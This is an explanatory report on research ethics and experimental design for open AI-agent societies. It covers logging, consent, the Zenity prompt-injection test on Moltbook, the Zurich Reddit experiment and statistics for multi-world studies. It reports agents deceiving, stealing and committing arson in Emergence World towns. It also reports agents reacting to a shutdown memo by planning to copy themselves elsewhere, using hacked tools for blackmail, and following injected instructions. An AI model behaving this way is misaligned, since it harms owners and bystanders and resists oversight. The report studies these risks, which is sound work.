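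The search also recognised only one common format for access keys. Zhang and colleagues had found far more apparent keys in a shorter period, so the narrower search may have missed some. Brach and colleagues describe their data as "privacy-reduced but not guaranteed anonymous" and promise to act on removal requests within 30 days. However, they cannot remove the same text from other archives, and Gautam and colleagues publish posts in their original form. Redacting one copy of a secret therefore gives little protection once a host has displayed it publicly.

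### Separate stores with different rules

The host can avoid much of the conflict by splitting the log into trade data and agents' messages, because an investigator may need the numbers from a trade years later but the messages for only a few months.

| Store | Contents | Who may read it | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Times, event types, pseudonyms, balances, fingerprints | Host's staff and approved researchers | Life of the world plus five years |
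| Content | Messages, prompts, agents' notes, stated reasons | Safety staff; owners, for their own agents; researchers, after redaction | 90 days |
| Identity | Owners' names and contact details | Two staff members together, for a recorded incident | Until 90 days after the owner's last agent leaves |
| Incident files | Copies of records about a reported harm | Investigators; affected people, for the parts about them | Until the case and any appeal end |
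| Public totals | Daily counts, leaving out very small groups | Anyone | No limit |

The software should remove passwords and access keys before it saves anything, since investigators don't need them. The retention periods are starting points that a host should adjust within the limits of data protection law. For example, the host can count the reports of harm that arrive after it has deleted the relevant messages, and extend the 90-day period if there are many.

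Deleting a message would normally break the hash chain, so the ledger can hold a fingerprint of the message while the content store holds the text. Someone could easily recover a short message, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by trying every possible number. The software should add a long random value to each message before calculating its fingerprint, and keep that value with the text. When the host deletes both, the chain still works and the remaining fingerprint reveals nothing useful.

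The host should also log each time someone reads the content or identity store, and have a person outside that team check those entries. If the host itself may be at fault, the outside organisation that holds the fingerprints can check whether anyone has altered the ledger.

Under this scheme, the host can still rebuild balances and trades after 90 days, but not conversations or the prompts behind an agent's decisions. Researchers have to finish analyzing the text by then or ask owners for permission to keep a sample. Researchers who run a controlled world with invented characters and no outside contact can keep everything, because there are no owners or bystanders to protect.

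Text is affordable to store. The Observatory Archive holds 3.8 million posts and comments, along with its other tables, in 1.45 gibibytes. Full prompts take far more space. If each of 1,000 agents acts once a minute with a prompt of 80 kilobytes, the host collects about 115 gigabytes a day, or 10 terabytes in 90 days. Much of each prompt repeats the one before, so saving only the changes would reduce the total considerably.

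Reading a log takes more work than storing it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three outside auditors of an agent incident in 2026, told Inc.'s Russian edition that nobody could have made sense of the data without AI. A host that uses AI to read its logs should use models from more than one developer, because related models may share blind spots, a concern Exame attributes to the UK institute. Willison, the software developer, prefers detailed network logs and ordinary analysis tools, because a model that suspects another model is watching may try to deceive it. A network log can show that an agent contacted a particular website even if the agent never mentioned it, at least when the agent runs on the host's own servers.

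## Consent from owners and protection for bystanders

A detailed log of an open world inevitably records people as well as agents. An agent's owner can agree to be studied but has no authority to agree for a friend whose emails the agent can read. Researchers need to work out whose information a study will use and whom it will affect before they ask anyone for consent.

### Whose consent is at stake

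Studies of open worlds can involve agents' owners, people described in the owners' files, people the agents contact, and spectators. For each group, researchers should ask whether they will only observe people, intervene by changing something people experience, or collect information that identifies them.

| Person | What researchers may observe | How they may intervene | Identifiable information |
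|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Commands to the agent and the agent's response | Sending the agent a test message or changing its rules | Contact details, network address, private instructions |
| Person described in an owner's files | Only what the agent reads or repeats | Rarely, unless the agent acts on what it reads | Emails, calendar entries, photographs |
| Person whom an agent contacts | Their reply | The contact itself, if the study prompts it | Name, address and reply |
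| Spectator | Which pages they read | Changing what the site shows them | Account name or network address |

Owners and spectators chose to visit the world. People who appear in an owner's files or whom an agent contacts are bystanders, and they may learn about the study only when something goes wrong.

### Who is a human subject under US rules?

The Common Rule is the US government's policy on research with people, and ethics committees called institutional review boards apply it. It covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, so a private company's security test usually falls outside it. But its definitions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), are useful to any host.

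Research is a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A host is doing research if it lowers a spending limit for half the owners so that it can publish a comparison, but not if it lowers the limit to stop fraud.

A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information. An agent is therefore not a subject, and the number of planks it bought is not information about a person. However, an owner's commands to an agent are information about the owner if the researcher is studying how people steer their agents.

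The researcher must also get the information in a way the definition covers. The definition covers information obtained through interaction, such as talking to someone, or through intervention, which includes changing a person's environment for research. Even if the researcher has no contact with the person, it covers identifiable private information that the researcher obtains, studies or generates. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out who the person is.

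Scraping public agent posts involves no contact with anyone, and most posts contain nothing private, so many such studies have no human subjects. Posts that repeat something from the inbox of an agent's owner are more difficult. The sender of an email could reasonably expect it to stay private, so it may still count as private information after the agent publishes it. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) exempts research that reuses identifiable private information if that information is publicly available. The exemption applies regardless of who made the information public, so it leaves the sender with little protection.

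A study can meet the legal requirements and still upset the people it studies. Researchers at Liverpool John Moores University and elsewhere reported ethical approval for a paper based on public Reddit posts but retracted it after the community complained, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025). Many researchers do not report an ethics review. In a 2021 survey of studies using Reddit data, only 13.9% mentioned a term such as "institutional review board".

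Sending a test message to someone's agent is harder to classify. The agent isn't a person, so the message is an interaction with a subject only if it reaches the owner. But it may be an intervention in the owner's environment, because the agent works with the owner's accounts and may run on the owner's computer. If the agent refuses, the researcher learns about software, but if it replies with a line from its owner's calendar, the researcher has obtained information about a person. Since researchers can't know in advance which reply they will get, they should treat these tests as research on human subjects.

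Changing the world's rules for half the owners is an intervention, and the owners are subjects if researchers then study how they respond. The Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioural interventions, but only if adult subjects agree beforehand. In a close parallel from Wayne State University's guidance (2018), researchers who change the timing of a public walk signal and film the pedestrians cannot use the exemption unless the pedestrians agreed in advance. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, reasons in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that a review adds little when the risk is low and prior agreement already respects people's autonomy.

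Even with prior agreement, the exemption covers only brief interventions, so a rule change lasting two months would probably need a review. A review board can waive consent for minimal-risk research that would be impracticable without the waiver, but the researchers have to ask first.

Hosts may object that they routinely change their rules without asking anyone. Facebook was in a similar position in 2014, when critics attacked it for secretly altering thousands of news feeds to see how users' moods changed. The company defended the study's purpose but later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

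### How EU law differs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It applies even if the information is public and the researcher didn't intervene. Scraping posts that contain personal data therefore falls under the GDPR, even if the study has no human subjects under the Common Rule.

Researchers need a lawful basis for using the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The research provisions relax other duties, so researchers may reuse data collected for a different purpose, keep it for longer, and skip notifying each person if this would take disproportionate effort. In return, they must use safeguards, such as replacing names with pseudonyms. Using information about health, ethnicity or political opinions needs additional justification.

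A test message to an agent involves personal data if the researcher records the owner's network address or the reply contains information about a person. In a rule-change experiment, the GDPR covers the records of how owners behaved, but not whether it was acceptable to change the rules. A host in the EU therefore needs an ethics review as well as a data-protection check.

Agents also make it harder to say where data go. Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* points out that OpenClaw sends content to outside model providers, which may process it in other countries under their own terms. A consent form that covers only the host's servers would omit this transfer and processing.

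### Zenity's test on Moltbook

In under a week, the security company Zenity Labs used posts on Moltbook to get strangers' agents, at more than 1,000 endpoints in over 70 countries, to visit a web page it controlled. Zenity counted each unique internet address as one endpoint, so the number of owners may have been different. It wanted to know how many agents were active, where they were running and whether a stranger's post could direct them. It went no further than having each agent request the page, which was harmless. Zenity recorded the addresses and plotted them on a public map.

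The test has a good defence as security research. A criminal could have used the same access to steal data, and owners are better off learning about that access from a harmless request. A laboratory test couldn't have shown how many live agents would respond, and a warning would have led some owners to disconnect theirs. Security researchers also routinely scan the internet for vulnerable machines without asking the owners.

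But a scan normally sends a standard request that machines are set up to answer. Zenity instead got agents to follow a stranger's instruction, and some of those agents could probably read their owners' email and files. Zenity had no way to check what each agent was connected to. Other agents also republished versions of its posts, so Zenity did not fully control how far the test spread.

The GDPR may also have applied to the addresses, since at least 146 of the endpoints were in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Spain. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that an internet address can be personal data if whoever holds it has a legal way of identifying the user.

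Under the Common Rule, a study poses minimal risk if it exposes people to no more risk than they ordinarily meet in daily life. For tests on agents, the baseline should be an ordinary owner's life rather than the worst forum the agent visits. Zenity's defenders could also argue that its test posed only minimal risk because Moltbook agents come across hostile posts every day, but that reasoning would allow researchers to take greater risks with people whose surroundings are already dangerous.

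The case for a small test is strong, but it is weaker for the test Zenity ran. A few dozen responses would have proved that a stranger can direct other people's agents. Zenity needed more responses to estimate how many agents were active, but it could have published totals by country without a map of individual addresses.

Wiz's review of Moltbook, which Fortune describes as non-intrusive, also gave a researcher access to personal information, but Wiz was testing the host's system, not the owners' agents. Wiz could report the fault to Moltbook, whereas no single party could have fixed all the agents that responded to Zenity.

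### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich had already run a covert experiment on people rather than agents. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI-powered accounts posted 1,783 comments there between November 2024 and March 2025, according to The Decoder.

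*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,061 posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first kind used only the post. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had previously won a delta. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it appeared.

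Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, general ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The researchers excluded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478, so the comparison is less reliable than it would seem from the original number of posts.

None of the forum's members knew about the experiment. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to a post by the moderators that Retraction Watch covered in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). According to iAfrica, the instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

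If the Common Rule had applied, the forum's members would plainly have been human subjects, because the researchers communicated with them and studied their replies. The guesses about their ethnicity and politics might also have counted as private information that the researchers generated, at least for members whose real identities were easy to find.

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the committee's role was more limited. Swissinfo reports that it considered the Reddit study in April 2024 as one of four planned projects and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules fully, and they did neither. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Radivojevic, Reinking and colleagues (2025) add in *Public Discourse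 Sandbox* that the lead researcher changed the experiment without telling the committee. According to the university, the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, so the researchers themselves were responsible for it.

After the moderators complained, the university's committee gave the project leader a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and did not try to block publication. The researchers first said the study was too important to abandon, even though it broke the forum's rules. They later apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

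Much of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. The committee's examples of risk were harms to individual users, such as trauma. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about harm to the forum itself, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with real people. Reviewers who consider participants one at a time can miss this kind of damage. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them about the risks even when the risks are low.

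The researchers said that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. That may be true of labelling each comment, but they could still have asked for permission from the moderators, who had helped with earlier studies. A refusal would have been a reason to run the experiment somewhere else.

### The Public Discourse Sandbox

One such place is the Public Discourse Sandbox, a platform built at the University of Notre Dame that works much like X. Radivojevic and colleagues designed it for experiments that would be unethical on a commercial site, and they cite the Zurich study as an example. Users need an account to see the live sandbox, and each must sign a research participation agreement. Researchers must describe each experiment and upload its ethics-board form. For now, people can join an experiment only if a researcher invites or approves them.

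Every user also accepts a rule stating that some accounts are AI and may be unlabeled. This addresses the Zurich team's objection. Participants know they may be talking to AI but not which accounts are AI, so researchers can still study whether it persuades them.

The main drawback of asking for consent is less realistic behavior, since people who know that researchers are watching may be more suspicious or better behaved. Recruitment is less of a problem, at least for short studies. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deliberate Lab* that 9,195 people took part in experiments on a similar Google platform in its first year. But researchers had created 597 experiments there, an average of about 15 participants each, so this doesn't show that a platform requiring consent can sustain a large society for months.

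The Public Discourse Sandbox is also not yet open in the sense used here, because researchers set up its AI accounts and support for agents that run elsewhere is still planned. Its agreement is another weakness for an open world. A single signature covers recording, analysis and access by approved partners, so someone who is willing to be recorded but doesn't want to share the data cannot take part.

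### Separate choices for owners

A host can avoid this by asking for each permission separately.

| Choice | What it covers | Can the owner refuse and still enter? | If the owner later withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | The world's rules, and the risk from other agents' messages | No | The agent leaves and its key stops working |
| Being logged | A basic safety log, plus optional research use of messages and commands | Only the research use | Research use stops, and the host deletes the text it no longer needs |
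| Data release | Including the agent's redacted records in a shared dataset | Yes | Later releases leave the agent out |
| Being experimented on | Random assignment to specified kinds of change | Yes | The agent returns to the ordinary rules |

The safety log has to be a condition of entry, because a host can't investigate harm without one. The host should tell owners this plainly and not call it consent, since owners can't refuse the log and still take part. Under the GDPR, the host would normally rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for keeping the log.

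The last choice should set limits. A host might ask permission to change posting allowances, fees or the order of the feed for up to eight weeks, and promise never to touch real money or contact anyone in an owner's address book. It could also ask to send harmless test instructions, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff. The host could then estimate how often agents obey such instructions. Zenity's test drew 1,000 responses but couldn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents read its posts. If 200 volunteers' agents all received a test and 10 obeyed, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Volunteers may be more careful than other owners, so the rate across all agents could be higher.

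Owners who refuse to take part in an experiment can still be affected by it if their agents share a world with the participants' agents. Suppose a world has 200 owners, each with one agent that posts its daily limit of ten times. 120 owners agree to experiments, and the host doubles the limit for 60 of them. If those 60 agents use their full limit, the total rises from 2,000 posts a day to 2,600, and the feed becomes 30% busier for the 80 owners who refused. The host should test changes like this in a separate world for volunteers. In the shared world, it should test only changes that will barely affect anyone else, and tell all the owners about them.

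Consent also has to come from the agent's owner. On Moltbook, the agent sends the registration request, so a consent form at that stage would record the agent's answer instead of the owner's. The host should put the consent choices on the page where the owner claims the agent, with the optional ones switched off by default.

An owner's permission can also become outdated. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, uses the term "data betrayal" for the gap between what people think they are agreeing to and what happens to their data. The risk is high on a site like Moltbook, whose host can change agents' instructions long after their owners signed up. A host should ask owners again before a change that gives their agents new powers or uses their data for a new purpose.

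### Bystanders and spectators

Bystanders have none of these choices, so the host has to design the environment to protect them. The simplest measure is to keep their information out by giving each agent a new email account and an empty calendar. If a study needs a real inbox, the owner should select particular messages and get permission from the people who wrote them.

Agents that may contact outsiders should say in their first message that they are AI agents in a research project, and give the address of a human who can stop further contact. The host can keep one list of people who have opted out and apply it to every agent. Researchers should ask before using someone's reply as data, since someone who answers a strange email has not agreed to take part in a study.

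Spectators need less protection if the host only counts their visits, and a notice on the page is usually enough. If researchers want to show spectators different versions of the feed and study how they react, the spectators become research subjects too and should be able to choose whether to take part.

### Minors and deception

The Common Rule's exemption for harmless interventions covers only adults. Its exemption for observing public behaviour covers children only if the researchers do not take part in what they observe, so a researcher who runs an agent in the same world may lose it. A cautious host could admit under-18s with a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, but leave them out of experiments and data releases. Reliable age checks, however, require the host to collect more information about everyone.

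Some experiments only work if participants do not know what is happening. For example, researchers cannot study how a false rumour spreads if they announce that it is false. Under the Common Rule, an exempt study can include deception if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose. A host could tell volunteers that some messages over the next month will be false, and promise to identify them afterwards. It should not plant false claims about real people, health or real money, because an owner might act on them before learning that they are false.

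This explanation, called a debriefing, is more complicated with agents. Qian and colleagues include a stage in their platform for showing participants what happened. This works for people, but an agent may have saved the false claim in its notes. In Emergence World 2, agents kept treating a planted memo as real for days after a correction. Researchers should correct the notes they can reach, give owners a short text to pass on to agents that run elsewhere, and then check whether agents still repeat the claim.

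### Withdrawal from a shared history

After an owner withdraws, other agents' records still contain traces of that owner's agent. For example, suppose agent 17 bought five planks from agent 52 for 12 coins. If agent 52's owner withdraws and the host deletes the trade, agent 17's records no longer show where the planks came from or how the coins were spent.

The host can keep the record of the trade but disconnect it from the owner by replacing agent 52's identifier with a random one, destroying the link to the owner's name, and deleting the agent's messages and notes. Where another agent's stored history quotes those messages, the host can replace the quoted text with a marker. The host can still replay the trade, but can no longer show what agent 52 said to win the sale.

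This doesn't always make the person anonymous. If only one agent ever built a bridge, everyone who was there will know whose agent it was. The host should then also remove the unusual detail from any data it shares, and ask other owners to delete their copies.

Withdrawal also gets harder over time, and the consent form should include the dates when the options change. Until the researchers fix the dataset for analysis, they can remove an owner's data completely. After that, they can leave the owner out of later releases but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, except where erasure would seriously impair research. A host shouldn't use that exception just to avoid work.

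Withdrawals can bias an experiment's results. Suppose 60 owners face higher fees and 60 keep the old ones, and 12 withdraw from the first group but only two from the second. The 48 who remain in the first group are probably those who minded the fees least, so comparing them with the 58 left in the second would make the fees look less harmful than they were. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group, even after deleting all other data about those who left.

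### What existing platforms ask of owners

The official guide to AIvilization describes the project as both a large-scale social experiment and an educational game. According to the guide, the project will train AI models on players' agents and the data players produce by guiding them. Players who read this know far more than the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment did. But the guide presents training as a goal of the whole project, and asking for consent to training separately would let people play without contributing data. The guide also describes the game as suitable for all ages, which makes rules for minors especially important.

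Moltbook replaced its five short rules with detailed terms in March 2026, after Meta bought it. Financial Express' *How Meta's new terms of service for Moltbook* reports that owners must be at least 13 or have a parent's consent, and that they are solely responsible for what their agents do. This applies regardless of how much control they have over the agent, according to Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios*. Accepting responsibility for an agent does not mean agreeing to research on it, and a contract with Moltbook does not give a company like Zenity the owners' permission. The age rule also admits 13-year-olds, who are too young for the adults-only exemption.

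Agentstown comes closest to separate consent for data release. Registering an agent does not grant a dataset licence, and researchers need an explicit agreement to access data and to publish. Owners have less choice about logging, because the town's public totals use every recorded visit. Agentstown also invites research teams to design small studies with it and agree on permissions in advance. If such a study changes the rules for some agents, the town and the research team would still have to ask each owner, because they can't consent on the owners' behalf.

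## How to design and analyse a controlled experiment on an agent society

A controlled experiment can show what causes a behaviour, but only if researchers run the simulation enough times to distinguish an effect from chance. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, point out that most published findings about simulated agent societies come from a single run.

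### Planning the worlds

Suppose researchers want to know whether labels protect agents from forged messages. They plan to send a town of ten agents a memo, supposedly from the town hall, telling everyone to move their credits to a "safe" account. They predict that fewer agents will pay within 48 hours if the software labels the memo "sender not verified". They can check this against the ledger without interpreting anything the agents write.

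Researchers should write down the hypothesis and the planned analysis before the first run, because a long simulation produces many other outcomes they could test. Emergence World's first study, for example, scored five worlds on 11 indicators. Comparing all ten pairs of worlds on every indicator would take 110 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, researchers should expect five or six of those to look significant by chance.

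Next, the researchers fix the population and the starting state, including the model version, prompts, roles, possessions and memories. Akkil and colleagues gave every agent the same resources, no memories of events and neutral relationships with the others. Memories need as much care as prompts. When Alisch and colleagues gave agents the accumulated memories of an agent with a strongly authoritarian character, the recipients' scores on personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the character descriptions instead had a slightly smaller effect. All twenty of these swaps used the same donor, so the 60% figure may not hold for less extreme characters.

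Researchers can also control what each agent knows. *Flag Game* (2026) presents a game in which the experimenters know the right answer and decide which part of the evidence each agent sees. An agent with useless evidence can rely only on what its neighbours tell it, so researchers can study how it weighs that information. In the real incident the paper discusses, agents sent more than 70,000 messages, and nobody controlled what evidence each agent saw.

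The researchers then choose what to vary. In the label experiment, they vary one line of text. Changing the model is less precise, because models differ in how well they use tools, how much they write and how they treat rules. If a town dies out after a change of model, its new agents may have been violent or just bad at earning a living.

Researchers should assign conditions to worlds at random and spread both conditions across servers and dates. If all the labelled worlds ran in the first week and the model's developer updated the model in the second, any effect of the update would look like an effect of the label. Researchers should also fix the number of worlds in advance, because a team that checks its results after every run and stops once they look significant will report too many false effects.

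A planned shock, such as the memo, should reach every world at the same simulated time and through the same channel. To learn what the memo itself does, the researchers also need worlds that receive a harmless memo instead. They can save a running town just before the shock and continue it twice, once with each memo. Because the two copies share their history up to that point, earlier events can't explain a later difference between them. But ten copies of one town show only how that town would react, so the researchers still need several original towns.

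Measurement can also disturb a run. An agent that answers a questionnaire about trust may save the questions in its notes and mention them to its neighbours. Alisch and colleagues avoided this by copying every agent, with its memory, at scheduled times and testing the copies outside the running world, so the original agents never encountered the tests. This method takes extra computing and requires each agent's complete state, so it would not work for agents on their owners' computers.

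### Emergence World's first study

Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. One town ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT-5-mini, while the fifth mixed all four models. The agents' roles, places, rules, tools, news and starting resources were the same in every town. Agents had to keep earning energy and died if they ran out.

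| Town | Agents alive on day 15 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 | Moderate activity, with some disagreement |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | The most votes of any town, but close to deadlock |
| Grok | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 4 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 | Proposals, but no votes |

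Crimes here are completed punches, thefts and arsons. The Grok total comes from Verdict, and the totals for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe*.

In these totals, the Gemini town has almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but its agents had much longer to commit them. Ten agents living for 15 days make 150 agent-days, so the Gemini town had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Grok agents lived for at most 40 agent-days in total, so their rate was at least 4.6 too. After this adjustment, deception rates in the Claude and Grok towns also look similar, at 0.12 confirmed cases per agent per day for Claude and at least 0.10 for Grok.

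The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes Claude as "the safest". The Claude town was the safest by crime, but it had the most confirmed deceptions. In nearly all of them, agents begged for credits while hiding what they had. The town's orderly politics may also be less healthy than they look, since Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents failed to keep themselves alive.

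In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes, and the third committed three. Antena 3 reports that Flora and Mira fell in love, lost faith in the town's government and set fire to the town hall, the pier and an office tower. Mira later broke off the relationship and ended its own life. Crime rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could reflect growing restraint, but the deaths of most of the agents, including Mira, could also explain it.

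The mixed town is the main evidence for what Akkil and colleagues call "normative drift", in which an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours' norms. Verdict reports that agents which had followed the rules among agents of the same model began to break them in the mixed town. For the Claude agents, the evidence is three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. The Grok agents' rate of rule-breaking fell by much more than the Claude agents' rate rose, but that result comes from three agents in one town.

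The survivors also tried to add a resident named Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the agents wrote a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Researchers who measured the population from town hall decisions instead of counting residents would have wrongly recorded an increase.

### Why one world per condition is not enough

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but published one "representative" run of each. They write that the numbers varied between runs while the general character of each town stayed the same. Readers cannot tell how much the numbers varied, and "several" may mean only three runs. Even if all three had the same outcome, that would be weak evidence that the outcome is typical, because one that occurs in only 37% of runs will appear in all three about 5% of the time. The researchers accordingly make no statistical claim about which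 model is better.

One published town per model is too few to separate the model's effect from luck. The Grok town may have collapsed because of Grok, or because an early theft happened to set off a chain of revenge. Luck can matter a great deal in these systems. In De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiments, identical groups with identical starting positions sometimes ended on opposite sides.

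Adding agents to the same town does little to help, because the agents share its shortages, laws and quarrels. When Flora burns down the town hall, nobody can vote there. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of agents in each world and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same world. If ρ is 0, the agents can be treated as independent, and if it is 1, all agents in a world have the same outcome. With ten agents per world and a correlation of 0.5, D is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Fifty agents in five worlds then provide as much information as about nine independent agents (50 / 5.5).

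The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from one world per condition, because they need to see how much worlds under the same condition differ. But the formula shows that money is better spent on more towns than on larger ones. Increasing each of the five towns to 100 agents would raise the effective number only from 9.1 to 9.9, while running ten towns of ten agents would raise it to 18.

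The unit of analysis should therefore be the world. The simplest approach is to calculate one number for each world and compare them. In the label experiment, the researchers might run three towns with the label and three without, and count how many of the ten agents in each town obey the forged memo. Suppose the counts are 0, 1 and 4 in the labelled towns, and 5, 9 and 10 in the unlabelled towns.

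An exact permutation test measures how unusual this split would be if the label made no difference. Each town would then have had the same result with or without the label, and only chance decided which three received it. There are 20 ways to choose three towns out of six. Only two of them, the actual assignment and the one that swaps the two groups, separate the towns this sharply. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. A test that treated the 60 agents as independent would give a p-value well below 0.0001 for the same data.

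No result from three towns per condition could do better, however large the effect.

| Worlds per condition | Ways to assign the conditions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Comparing two conditions requires at least four worlds in each to reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and then only if every world in one condition scores higher than every world in the other. With five worlds each, the scores can overlap slightly. A study with five conditions has ten pairs to compare, and a standard correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005. Each condition would then need six worlds, or 30 in total.

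If the researchers continue each saved town twice, once under each condition, they can swap the conditions only within each pair, so *n* pairs have 2ⁿ possible assignments. The smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, with five pairs and 0.03 with six. Pairing can still be worthwhile when towns develop very differently, because each town is compared with itself.

A p-value of 0.10 from six towns does not show that the label is useless. The researchers should publish the result from every town, so others can see the size of the difference and add more runs.

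### Emergence World 2 and its planned attacks

Emergence AI's second study began on 29 June 2026 and added planned shocks. Qubit describes eight towns with identical starting states. Seven each ran on a single model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of models. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the trial lasted 16 days.

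The new Grok town ended on day four. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that the town's agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The earlier Grok town, which ran on an older version of the model, also died out within four days, so bad luck is now a less likely explanation.

On day four, the researchers started a false-link campaign in three waves. The first two messages, one anonymous and one in a resident's name, linked to a page that offered free credits and ready-made code. The third contained the code itself, to reach agents that had not followed the links.

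All ten agents in the Gemini town encountered the attack. One correctly identified it within minutes, and others received warnings. Yet the town's money went to accounts named by the attacker, and internal data went to an outside server. The agent that used the code to raise its own balance burned down the bank three days later because it believed, as the attacker's page had suggested, that the system's fault would create new money. The agent that had identified the attack later copied the attacker's style to trick its neighbours out of credits. By then, agents could fall for the scam without seeing the original message.

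The second attack, on day ten, was a forged memo from the town hall claiming that human lawmakers planned to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. According to Qubit, agents in every town reacted before checking the claim. Agents in the Gemini town invented a parallel world they could supposedly copy themselves into, and agreed to move there together at 8 p.m. They passed their first constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the memo, passed five more later, and voted unanimously to dissolve the bank. Agents in the DeepSeek town found no such law, but their correction did little to change beliefs in the town.

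On day 13, a search tool appeared in five public places and let any agent read the others' private diaries and notes. The researchers told the agents that the tool came from a hack, so none could mistake it for a legitimate service. Nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one curious agent. In the Qwen town, an agent said that integrity mattered more than access, then searched others' files six times for secrets it could use as blackmail. The GPT-5.5 agents ran only 11 searches, all to find out what had leaked about themselves.

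Emergence AI's researchers concluded that recognising a threat and acting safely are separate. An experiment should record whether each agent identified the attack and whether it then did what the attacker wanted. Scoring only what agents wrote would make the Gemini town look well defended. It is also useful to report what share of the agents that recognised the attack still complied.

Emergence World 2 shows that an agent can recognise an attack and still carry it out, because one clear case is enough to establish this. It cannot show that GPT-5.5 respects privacy more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, since each model had only one town and a single agent made most of Gemini's searches. It also cannot isolate the effect of each attack, because every surviving town received all three in the same order. The scam on day four may have changed how agents treated the memo on day ten. A better design would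 vary the order and leave some towns unattacked. The researchers also had to tighten the Claude town's rules partway through, when its agents tried to contact real people.

### Ten long runs or hundreds of small ones

Two other studies used many more runs, in opposite ways. Alisch and colleagues ran one world ten times from the same starting state, for about 700 hours in total, and took 11 sets of copies in each run. The world's fifty agents had no task. Each had a written character and a memory, and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats.

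In all ten worlds, almost all the agents were in contact at first, but most pairs soon stopped talking. Each hour, a talking pair had about a 57% chance of falling silent and a 4% chance of becoming "sustained", meaning it had contact in at least seven hours in a row. A pattern found in ten runs out of ten is much better established than one found in three out of three. A pattern that occurred in only 74% of such worlds would appear in all ten runs about 5% of the time.

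The team also tested whether the same pairs of agents formed in different worlds. Two popular agents would often pair up by chance, so the researchers compared the real worlds with shuffled versions that kept each agent's number of sustained partners but changed who those partners were. Pairs that formed in at least four worlds were 1.9 times as common as in the shuffled versions, and pairs that formed in at least five were 2.7 times as common. Some of the social structure therefore came from the particular agents rather than from chance in a single run.

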